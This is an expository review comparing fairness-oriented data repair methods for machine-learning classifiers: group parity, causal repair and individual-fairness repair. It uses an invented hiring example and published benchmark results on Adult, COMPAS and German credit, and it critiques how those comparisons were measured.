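iFlipper's lead over LFR and iFair is partly a result of how Zhang and colleagues measured success. iFlipper reduces disagreement along the edges of a graph, and the consistency score measures disagreement along the edges of a graph built by the same rule. LFR and iFair can't use that graph. The test isn't circular, since the score depends on predictions about new people, but the comparison with PFR is more informative because PFR can work with any similarity graph.

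Nearly constant predictions also score well on consistency. When Lahoti and colleagues tuned LFR and iFair for consistency alone, the scores on Adult were 0.99 to 1.00, but AUC fell to 0.51 or 0.52, barely better than guessing. iFlipper's accuracy is too high for its predictions to be nearly constant, but some of its gain in consistency could come from giving fewer people a favourable prediction. A comparison with an unrepaired classifier that uses a stricter cutoff would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't include one.

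An average over all pairs also hides which people the remaining inconsistency affects. Ben-David and colleagues adapt measures of individual unfairness to show how harm is distributed between subgroups, while keeping the evidence about each person.

Similar people can have different labels even when both labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues treat any label that reduces individual fairness as biased, but in the COMPAS data the label records whether a person was arrested again. If two similar people each have a 30% chance of being rearrested, their labels will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. A repair that then makes their labels agree changes a correct label to an incorrect one.

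Such flips may do little harm to yes-or-no predictions, which helps explain why iFlipper lost so little accuracy. In a neighbourhood where 30% of people have label 1, the most accurate prediction for everyone is 0, and it stays 0 after the repair changes those 1s to 0s. The flips can distort predicted probabilities more, because a model trained on the repaired labels could learn that the chance of label 1 is close to zero instead of 30%. That would mislead a lender who sets interest rates by risk.

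If the labels are prejudiced, the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The test data keep their original labels, so reproducing an unfair rejection counts as a success and correcting it can count as an error.

iFlipper also can't detect a prejudice that affects all of a person's neighbours. Suppose five women with gaps in their employment history are each other's nearest neighbours. If a prejudiced manager rejected all five, there is no violation and nothing to repair. If the manager hired one of them, her label disagrees with the other four. The cheapest way to remove all four violations is to change her label to "rejected".

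## Can the three aims be met together?

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity, a causal criterion and individual fairness together if the groups are alike in everything that matters for the decision. When the groups differ, the aims usually conflict, and how much they conflict depends on the user's assumptions. The invented table below shows this for a firm with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The firm recorded only their sex, whether they had experience and whether it hired them.

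| | Men hired | Women hired | All hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 64 of 100 |
| Inexperienced | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 100 |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |

The overall gap is 38 percentage points.

### Six repairs of one table

If the number of hires stays at 82, demographic parity requires a hiring rate of 41% for each sex. Massaging would relabel 19 rejected women as hired and 19 hired men as rejected. Experienced applicants get higher scores, so all 19 women would come from the 24 experienced women the firm rejected. The 19 men would be all 12 inexperienced hires and 7 of the experienced ones. Among experienced applicants, 35 of 40 women and 41 of 60 men would then be labelled as hired, so the repair would reverse the firm's preference for men instead of removing it. Reweighing satisfies demographic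 parity equally well, with 41% for each sex, but it also brings the hiring rates of men and women with the same experience within 5 percentage points of each other.

Independent coupling, the causal repair of Salimi and colleagues, pools men and women who have the same admissible attributes. If experience is admissible, every experienced applicant gets a 64% chance of a favourable label and every inexperienced one an 18% chance. The overall rates are

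men: 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 18% = 45.6%

women: 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 18% = 36.4%.

The remaining gap of 9.2 points comes entirely from the men's greater experience. If the user lists nothing as admissible, the label must be independent of experience as well as sex, so everyone gets a 41% chance. This satisfies demographic parity but removes all evidence from the table that the firm valued experience.

Suppose that, in the label flipping of Zhang and colleagues, two applicants count as similar if they have the same experience, and the user allows no violations. The repair with the fewest flips gives everyone the more common label at their level of experience. It changes 36 experienced applicants to "hired" and 18 inexperienced ones to "rejected", 54 flips in total. The hiring rates become 60% for men and 40% for women.

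The distance might also include a proxy, such as a hobby that every woman lists and no man does, with enough weight to make every man dissimilar to every woman. The repair with the fewest flips then changes the less common label in each of the four groups: 12 experienced men, 16 experienced women, 12 inexperienced men and 6 inexperienced women. After these 46 flips, 60% of the men and none of the women have a favourable label. Consistency is perfect, and this repair took fewer flips than the one that compared men with women.

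| Repair | Experienced men | Experienced women | Inexperienced men | Inexperienced women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 22% |
| Massaging | 68% | 88% | 0% | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| Reweighing | 65% | 62% | 17% | 21% | 41% | 41% |
| Coupling, experience admissible | 64% | 64% | 18% | 18% | 45.6% | 36.4% |
| Coupling, nothing admissible | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
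| Flipping, by experience | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Flipping, with the proxy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Many of these differences disappear if a classifier predicts the more common label for each combination of sex and experience. After massaging, reweighing, coupling with experience admissible, or flipping by experience, it accepts every experienced applicant and nobody else. This means it accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, so the two parity repairs equalize the labels but leave a 20-point gap in the decisions. Without any repair, the classifier accepts only experienced men, and flipping with the proxy doesn't change these decisions. After coupling with nothing admissible, it rejects everyone.

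When experience is both the admissible attribute and the measure of similarity, causal repair and individual fairness both let the label depend on experience but not on sex. However, the causal condition allows people with the same experience to have different labels. In the original table, 64 × 36 + 18 × 82 = 3,780 pairs of equally experienced applicants have different labels. Coupling leaves this number unchanged because it only moves hires from one sex to the other. Flipping by experience reduces it to zero and also satisfies the causal condition.

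Adding demographic parity is harder. Suppose the firm gives every experienced applicant a chance e of being hired and every inexperienced one a chance i. The gap between men and women is

(0.6e + 0.4i) − (0.4e + 0.6i) = 0.2(e − i),

which is zero only if e = i. This firm can therefore meet all three aims only by ignoring experience. If equal numbers of men and women had experience, it could meet them all and still prefer experienced applicants.

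### When individual fairness implies parity

Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the difference in any two people's treatment is at most the distance between them, the gap in treatment between two groups is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. If we picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible records, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

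Pairing each woman in the example with a man shows why. In 40 pairs both applicants are experienced, in 40 both are inexperienced, and in the last 20 the woman is inexperienced and the man is experienced. The firm must treat both people in each of the first 80 pairs identically. If the distance between the two levels of experience is δ, its treatment of the two people in each of the last 20 pairs can differ by at most δ. The average difference between women and men is therefore at most 0.2δ. Every way of pairing people gives an upper limit on this gap, and the lowest of these limits is the earthmover distance.

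If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap as large as the limit. With δ = 1, the firm can hire all experienced applicants and nobody else, which gives the full 20 points. Coupling produces rates of 64% and 18%, which require δ to be at least 0.46, and 0.2 × 0.46 gives the gap of 9.2 points. If a proxy puts every man at a distance of 1 from every woman, the limit rises to 100 points, and individual fairness no longer restricts discrimination between the sexes.

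Dwork and colleagues describe problems both with and without parity when groups differ greatly. In their example, a protected group makes up 10% of the population. About 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else, and a lender shows a better offer to people with high scores. If the lender must satisfy parity and also treat people with similar scores alike, it has to treat practically everyone the same. Without parity, a hostile lender could satisfy individual fairness while showing everyone with a low score an insulting message instead of the ordinary offer. This would drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of other people.

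The proposed compromise keeps parity but keeps individual fairness only within each group. It gives each member of the protected group probabilities of being treated like particular members of the other group, and keeps the average distance between the people matched this way as small as possible. In the hiring example, the firm would treat an experienced woman like an experienced man. It would treat an inexperienced woman like an experienced man a third of the time and like an inexperienced man otherwise. If the firm hires every experienced man and no inexperienced men, it then hires 60% of each sex. Inexperienced women have a 33% chance of being hired and inexperienced men have none, but the firm can't deliberately fill its places with the least experienced women.

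Relaxing individual fairness by a constant factor doesn't solve the problem either. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the predictor with the smallest average squared error among those that satisfy demographic parity can't satisfy individual fairness, even if we multiply all the distances by a large number. One of the conditions is that the original predictions violate parity. The compromise above runs into this difficulty because inexperienced men and women are at a distance of 0 from each other, and any multiple of 0 is still 0. Less accurate predictors can satisfy both requirements, for example by giving everyone the same score.

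### Are the recorded differences real?

Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the distances so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the records differ.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker would ideally use from the attributes in the records. A college may care about perseverance, for instance, but have only a survey score. Nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, so a guarantee of fairness requires an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

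- **"What you see is what you get."** The distances between people's records closely match the real distances between the people.
- **"We're all equal."** The groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large difference in the records comes from how society shapes or measures people.

The second assumption can also be a moral choice. A college might accept that applicants from different groups are unequally prepared but refuse to count differences that come from the quality of their local schools. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives recorded reoffending as an example of distorted measurement, because the record also depends on whom the police arrest.

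Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different method. If the records describe people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), treating people with similar records alike also means treating people who are truly similar alike. If the groups don't really differ ("we're all equal"), equalizing their outcomes avoids discrimination no matter how distorted the records are. Neither method is reliable under the other assumption.

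Both methods fail when the groups really differ but the records exaggerate the difference. Suppose 55 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women have the skills the firm needs, but 60 men and 40 women have recorded experience. If the firm could hire exactly the skilled applicants, the gap in hiring rates would be 10 points. Hiring everyone with recorded experience gives a gap of 20 points, and demographic parity gives none.

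Causal repair lets the user combine the two assumptions. A user who lists experience as admissible accepts the recorded difference in experience between men and women, while coupling treats equally experienced men and women as equally deserving of a job. If the user lists nothing as admissible, the repair goes further than "we're all equal", because coupling then treats experience as irrelevant for everyone.

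Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, builds on this distinction. He argues that the important disagreement is about what caused the differences, and that either kind of measure can express either view:

| Assumed cause of the differences | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust social structures | Distances adjusted for group membership | Demographic parity |
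| Personal choices | Distances between the records as they are | Equal calibration |

Equal calibration means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies equally well in each group, so it permits different acceptance rates. Binns illustrates an adjusted distance with a college that counts one group's SAT scores as 100 points higher to make up for adversity. Likewise, if a bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to repay, it could correct for this before comparing men's and women's repayment records.

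A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse unadjusted record could object to either the adjusted distance or demographic parity. Binns argues that in both cases the man really disagrees with the bank's explanation of the records. Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people more as individuals. An individually fair model still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded attributes, even if a closer look might reveal differences between them.

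This argument shows that nobody has to choose between individual and group fairness as moral principles, but it doesn't remove the conflict in the hiring example. Once the firm settles on a distance that leaves men with more relevant experience, it can't hire by experience and also satisfy parity. The firm might also want parity for reasons unrelated to the cause of the gap, such as a more diverse workforce, and then a better explanation of the records wouldn't resolve the conflict. Binns acknowledges that his table covers only the two extremes. If injustice explains half of the difference in experience, an adjusted distance can correct for that half, while exact parity removes the whole gap.

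### What each aim needs and guarantees

The table compares the three aims as goals for data repair.

| | Group parity | Causal repair | Individual-fairness repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user supplies** | The protected attribute and the rate to equalize | The protected attribute and the admissible attributes | A similarity measure and a limit on violations |
| **Main assumption** | A gap in that rate is unjust, whatever its cause | Influence through admissible attributes is legitimate, and the records contain the other legitimate reasons for decisions | The similarity measure is right, and so is the more common label among similar people |
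| **What the repair guarantees** | Equal rates in the repaired data | No effect of the protected attribute on a reasonable classifier once the admissible attributes are fixed | No more disagreement between similar people's labels than the user allows |
| **Typical failure** | The right number of people from each group, but the wrong people | Loss of useful information, or discrimination through an admissible attribute | Prejudice that affects all of a person's neighbours, or a proxy that keeps the groups apart |

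Only the guarantee for causal repair extends to the classifier's decisions. The other two cover just the repaired labels.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness compares each person's decision with the one they would have received as a member of another group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this amounts to little more than equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. If they are right, an analyst could skip the causal model and equalize those rates directly.

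They first prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that the unobserved background factors in the causal model, such as talent, are independent of the protected attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, changing every man's sex would not change the men's acceptance rate. But because men and women have the same mix of background factors, the men would then be accepted at the same rate as the women. The two original rates must therefore be equal.

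Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this result in an appendix to their original paper, where they call counterfactual fairness a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the result for the Berkeley case, assuming no confounding.

Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for the simplest causal graph, but not in general. One exception arises when something influences the protected attribute. Suppose the region where people grow up affects both their religion and their exam results. Changing an adult's religion wouldn't change where they grew up, so a predictor based on region is counterfactually fair, but its acceptance rates can still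 differ between religions. Path-specific versions, which allow some influence of the protected attribute, don't imply parity either.

The main dispute is about the reverse claim. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its prediction as if it were the unobserved background factor, and define a new predictor that outputs that factor. In this model, changing someone's sex can't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair by construction.

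The college with two biased departments, which satisfies parity, shows the weakness of this argument. The construction would treat "will be admitted" as a fixed trait that sex doesn't affect, although changing a qualified applicant's sex would always reverse the college's decision. Rosenblatt and Witter call the modification trivial and say they choose the causal model themselves. Silva objects that a quantity invented for a proof isn't a real cause.

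Silva also gives a counterexample in which each person's score is measured relative to their group's average and standard deviation. The disparate impact remover does something similar. In the invented SAT example, it gave a woman with 750, two standard deviations above the women's average, a repaired score of 625. If she would also have been two standard deviations above the average as a man, her repaired score would have been the same. But if the scores people would get as women and as men are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.5, her expected score as a man would be one standard deviation above the men's average, which gives a repaired score of 550. The repaired scores satisfy parity in both cases, and no experiment can measure the correlation, because nobody can take the test both as a man and as a woman.

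Rosenblatt and Witter show that a predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair in some causal model, while Silva shows that it can be unfair in another model that fits the same data. The two papers therefore largely address different questions, and neither establishes which model is true. But counterfactual fairness is a claim about a particular model, so calling it "basically equivalent" to parity is too strong.

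Silva also disagrees with Rosenblatt and Witter about experiments on the law school data. Rosenblatt and Witter tested two simple parity methods, which give each student the same relative position among all predictions as the student had within their own group. The typical errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the counterfactual method that infers each student's knowledge. The method that subtracts the estimated effects of race and sex had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions failed a test of demographic parity. Silva replies that such failures are little evidence about counterfactual fairness if the causal model is wrong.

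The parity methods also rank students within each group in the same order as the unrestricted predictions, while the counterfactual methods reorder them considerably. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more transparent and trustworthy. Silva questions why fair predictions should match the order of another predictor instead of the outcomes they are meant to predict.

If the background factors are independent of sex and no influence of sex is acceptable, someone checking a repair can treat a gap between men's and women's rates as proof that a predictor isn't counterfactually fair, but they would need more than equal rates to prove that it is.

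## What do experiments show when the repairs are compared?

Most experiments compare causal repairs with each other or individual-fairness repairs with each other. Only a few compare either kind with repairs that aim for group parity, and most of those experiments test causal repairs.

### Capuchin against two parity repairs

Salimi and colleagues compared Capuchin with the disparate impact remover and with Calmon and colleagues' optimized pre-processing. Optimized pre-processing requires a largely arbitrary rule for how bad each possible change to a record is. Salimi and colleagues therefore used simplified versions of Adult and COMPAS from earlier work, with values grouped into a few broad categories. The Adult version contained only age, education and sex.

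The experiments treated every attribute as admissible, so Capuchin had to remove only the direct effect of sex or race. Parity is harder to achieve because it also requires removing gaps that come from attributes such as education. Capuchin should therefore have some advantage in accuracy.

On the Adult dataset, all the methods significantly reduced the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), and Capuchin was the most accurate. Capuchin also brought the acceptance rates of men and women closer together, although it isn't designed to achieve parity.

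On COMPAS, the broad categories had already made the ROD in the labels statistically insignificant, so a causal repair had little to correct. Both parity repairs brought the two racial groups' rates closer together but increased the ROD, though not always significantly. All of Capuchin's methods were more accurate than optimized pre-processing, and all except MaxSAT were more accurate than the remover.

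Parity can raise the ROD, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of defendants with few prior convictions and 40% of those with many get a favourable prediction, whatever their race. If 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants have few convictions, the overall rates are 58% for white defendants and 52% for Black defendants. A repair could equalize them at 55% by lowering white defendants' rates by 3 points in both conviction groups and raising Black defendants' rates by 3 points in both. White defendants' odds of a favourable prediction would then be less than 0.8 times those of Black defendants with similar records.

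The experiment also put the two competing methods at a disadvantage, because Salimi and colleagues applied them only to the training data. Both are meant to transform new records as well. In the SAT example from the first section, the remover gives both sexes an average score of 475. A classifier that accepts everyone above 475 would accept half of each sex. The same cutoff applied to the original scores would accept 77% of women and 7% of men.

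### A wider comparison

*Through the Data Management Lens*, by Islam, Fariha, Meliou and Salimi, tests 18 versions of 13 methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. Seven of the versions repair data. This comparison is more independent than the previous experiment, but not completely, because Salimi also designed Capuchin.

Two of the causal repairs, by Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu, use a causal graph to decide which labels to change. One removes the protected attribute's influence along all paths, and the other limits only its direct effect. Islam and colleagues applied Capuchin with race, sex and marital or relationship status treated as inadmissible wherever they appeared, except for whichever attribute was the protected one.

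The table shows averages over five rounds of testing with logistic regression. The parity ratio is the lower group's acceptance rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means demographic parity. "Changed" is the share of people whose prediction changes when only their sex (Adult) or race (COMPAS) is changed.

| Repair | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity ratio | Adult: changed | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity ratio | COMPAS: changed |
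|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.27 | 7% | 68% | 0.57 | 10% |
| Reweighing | 77% | 0.79 | 0% | 61% | 0.94 | 26% |
| Disparate impact remover | 79% | 0.80 | 0% | 63% | 0.82 | 0% |
| Optimized pre-processing | 75% | 0.89 | 0% | 64% | 0.78 | 2% |
| Capuchin, MaxSAT | 81% | 0.61 | 4% | 62% | 0.74 | 9% |
| Capuchin, factorization | 78% | 0.61 | 5% | 62% | 0.61 | 2% |
| Zhang, Wu and Wu, all paths | 82% | 0.57 | 14% | 59% | 0.91 | 11% |
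| Zhang, Wu and Wu, direct effect | 81% | 0.21 | 1% | 64% | 0.81 | 5% |

The parity repairs came closer to parity than Capuchin on both datasets. On Adult this mostly came with lower accuracy, while on COMPAS accuracy was about the same for both kinds of repair. Islam and colleagues found that a method generally lowers accuracy more when the unrepaired classifier is further from the method's target, and on Adult the unrepaired classifier was very far from parity.

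Accuracy understates how much reweighing worsens predictions on Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone is 76% accurate. The reported precision and recall imply that the unrepaired classifier predicted a high income for about a quarter of men and 7% of women. The classifier trained on reweighed data did so for 7% to 9% of each sex. It reached near-parity mainly by predicting a high income for far fewer men, while the rate for women barely rose.

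On COMPAS, reweighing increased the share of people whose prediction depended on race from 10% to 26%. Consistent with this, Salimi and colleagues found that parity repairs can make a classifier treat people with similar records differently. But Islam and colleagues also estimate that the average direct effect of race after reweighing was only 1 percentage point. These figures are hard to reconcile because changing race in an ordinary logistic regression moves everyone's score in the same direction.

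They conclude that methods without a causal basis achieve statistical balance but worsen causal bias. Their averages for the three parity repairs mostly don't support this. The total effect is the change in the acceptance rate when an intervention changes everyone's sex or race. It fell from 16 points to between 4 and 14 on Adult, and from 27 to between 17 and 22 on COMPAS. The only clear increase was on the German data, where one of the three repairs, the remover, raised it from 13 points to 18.

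The estimates of the total effect are also doubtful. If nothing in the causal graph influences sex, the total effect is the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates. After reweighing, that gap on Adult was about 2 points, but the reported total effect was 14. Some of Capuchin's figures are also inconsistent with each other. On Adult, the factorization method's reported accuracy is 78%, but its precision and recall imply about 84%, unless its test data had an unusual share of high earners.

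The total effect isn't the right test of Capuchin, because it includes influence through education and occupation, which Capuchin is designed to allow. Islam and colleagues didn't measure the ROD, so their results can't confirm or refute the increase that Salimi and colleagues found on COMPAS.

### Speed, data errors and the choice of classifier

Reweighing and the remover were about as fast as methods that only adjust finished predictions. The causal repairs were far slower, and the running time of several repairs appeared to grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Capuchin's MaxSAT method instead became faster with more attributes, because it works best with small groups. Islam and colleagues ran everything on a single processor core, although Capuchin can divide its work among many.

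To test robustness, they damaged the COMPAS training data in three ways. They swapped some defendants' ages with their numbers of prior convictions, distorted the values of both attributes, and deleted some race and outcome values, then filled them in with standard software. Each time, the errors affected half of the Black defendants and 10% of the others.

Methods that act before or during training usually lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy. Reweighing lost only 2% to 4%, but it started out less accurate. Methods that aim at demographic parity stayed within about 5% of their earlier parity scores, while those that equalize error rates lost 8% to 20% on the fairness measures they target. One likely reason is that demographic parity doesn't depend on correct labels, although the wrong people may then be accepted.

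The choice of classifier mattered too. When Islam and colleagues combined each data repair with five types of classifier on Adult, the balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably. The amount of training data mattered less, since most methods gave stable results with 1,000 records and reweighing did so with as few as 100.

### How parity repairs perform now

Two recent benchmarks compare parity repairs but no causal ones. In August 2025, Oldfield and colleagues released FairPrep, a tool that measures the repaired data before anyone trains a classifier. The table shows their results for two datasets. In the table, the parity ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable labels divided by the other group's, and the consistency score compares neighbours' labels instead of a classifier's predictions for them.

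| Repair | Adult: parity ratio | Adult: consistency | COMPAS: parity ratio | COMPAS: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Reweighing | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Learning Fair Representations (LFR) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Reweighing achieves perfect parity by construction and leaves consistency unchanged because it changes no labels. The remover doesn't change labels either, so it could not have affected a ratio calculated from them. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from its apparent lack of effect that it is insufficient on its own, but a fair test would use a classifier's predictions.

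LFR achieved perfect consistency by changing the data drastically. It reduced the number of favourable labels from 11,687 to 4,664 on Adult and from 2,795 to 161 on COMPAS, and it gave all 1,000 people in the German data a favourable label. The paper says LFR often removes every favourable label on Adult and COMPAS, which its table contradicts. Even so, data this distorted would be of little use.

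Oldfield and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on Adult. Reweighing brought most of the fairness measures closer to parity across a range of cutoffs and left balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for people with favourable and unfavourable labels) about the same. Islam and colleagues, who used a single cutoff, found a less favourable result. A lower cutoff could restore many of the favourable predictions that reweighing removed in their test.

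*Where to Intervene?*, from July 2026, tests eight fairness methods on synthetic records generated under differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. The benchmark covers Adult, COMPAS, newer census data from Utah and a simulated dataset, with three types of classifier, twelve levels of privacy and 20 repetitions.

Reweighing was the steadiest of the three data repairs. It reduced the gap between groups in acceptance rates with a moderate loss of accuracy, but had less effect on the gap in acceptance rates among people with a favourable label. The remover made little difference, perhaps because the benchmark's uniform preparation of the data didn't suit it. LFR nearly eliminated the gaps but lost much more accuracy, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one label in the data, so training failed.

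Adjusting a classifier's finished predictions usually worked better than repairing its training data. The benchmark combines accuracy and gaps between groups into a single score, and the better of two adjustment methods beat the best data repair in 73% of 11,088 comparisons. The average advantage was small, about 0.02 on a scale where 0 is ideal.

Islam and colleagues had found the opposite: methods that adjust predictions were 2% to 5% less accurate than others with the same target. The noise in private synthetic data may explain part of the difference, since it disrupts training more than it disrupts a later correction. Islam and colleagues also tested whether predictions change when only a person's sex or race is changed, which the 2026 benchmark doesn't measure. One of the two successful methods equalizes error rates by using different rules for each group, and this change altered 35%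 of its predictions on Adult and 47% on COMPAS.

### No test of all three aims

No published study appears to test parity, causal and individual-fairness repairs on the same data. Islam and colleagues come closest, but they left out measures that depend on the similarity between people. They also excluded LFR and Pairwise Fair Representations because these methods need extra information specific to each dataset. Their test changes only sex or race, so it compares people who are otherwise identical, and they acknowledge that this is too rigid to capture how a classifier treats people who are merely similar.

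*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* considers only demographic parity and individual fairness. FairPrep measures the consistency of labels but includes no causal repair. Oldfield and colleagues list further individual-fairness measures as future work, and *Where to Intervene?* leaves individual and counterfactual fairness to later studies.

Researchers studying all three would have to include more methods and choose admissible attributes and a similarity measure for each dataset. The results could depend on both choices, so the researchers could report every method's parity ratio, ROD and consistency score for several sets of admissible attributes and several similarity measures.

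### What weakens the evidence

Methods tend to do best in tests their own designers set up. Feldman and colleagues reported that, at any level of fairness, some version of their repair was more accurate than competing methods on the Adult and German datasets. But they could vary both the strength of their repair and the classifier, while the results for the other methods came from existing implementations.

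The choice of measures has a similar effect. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023) uses causal measures to compare a causal form of reweighting with several methods, including one designed for demographic parity. The classifier can also differ between methods. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) tests a causal repair beside ordinary reweighing and a baseline that drops the protected attribute. It uses logistic regression for reweighing and a random forest for the baseline, so any difference between those two could come from the classifier.

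Nearly all of these studies use Adult and COMPAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different datasets. They also don't always use the same records. COMPAS has 7,214 defendants in the study by Islam and colleagues, 6,130 in that of Zheng and colleagues, 5,278 in FairPrep and 5,050 in *Where to Intervene?* Oldfield and colleagues warn that even small differences in how researchers prepare the data can change the results substantially.

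A deeper problem is that the Adult dataset records household income for married people. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women earn over $50,000, whoever they are married to. The chance that at least one spouse in a couple earns that much is then 36%. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women in the data are married, about 30% of the men and 25% of the women are recorded as having a high income, although both sexes are equally likely to earn one. A repair that removes this gap corrects a recording error rather than discrimination by employers.

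Biased test labels also distort the measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the hiring table from the previous section, a classifier that accepts only experienced men agrees with 77% of the firm's decisions. One that accepts every experienced applicant agrees with 73%, so fairness appears to reduce accuracy by 4 points. If the firm had hired women at the same rates as equally experienced men, the first classifier would agree with 63% of its decisions and the second with 75%.

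Simulations can avoid this problem if researchers create fair labels, add bias to the training data, and then test against the fair labels. *Where to Intervene?* includes simulated data with known biases, but takes its training and test records from the same generated table, so the test labels share any bias the simulation added to the labels.
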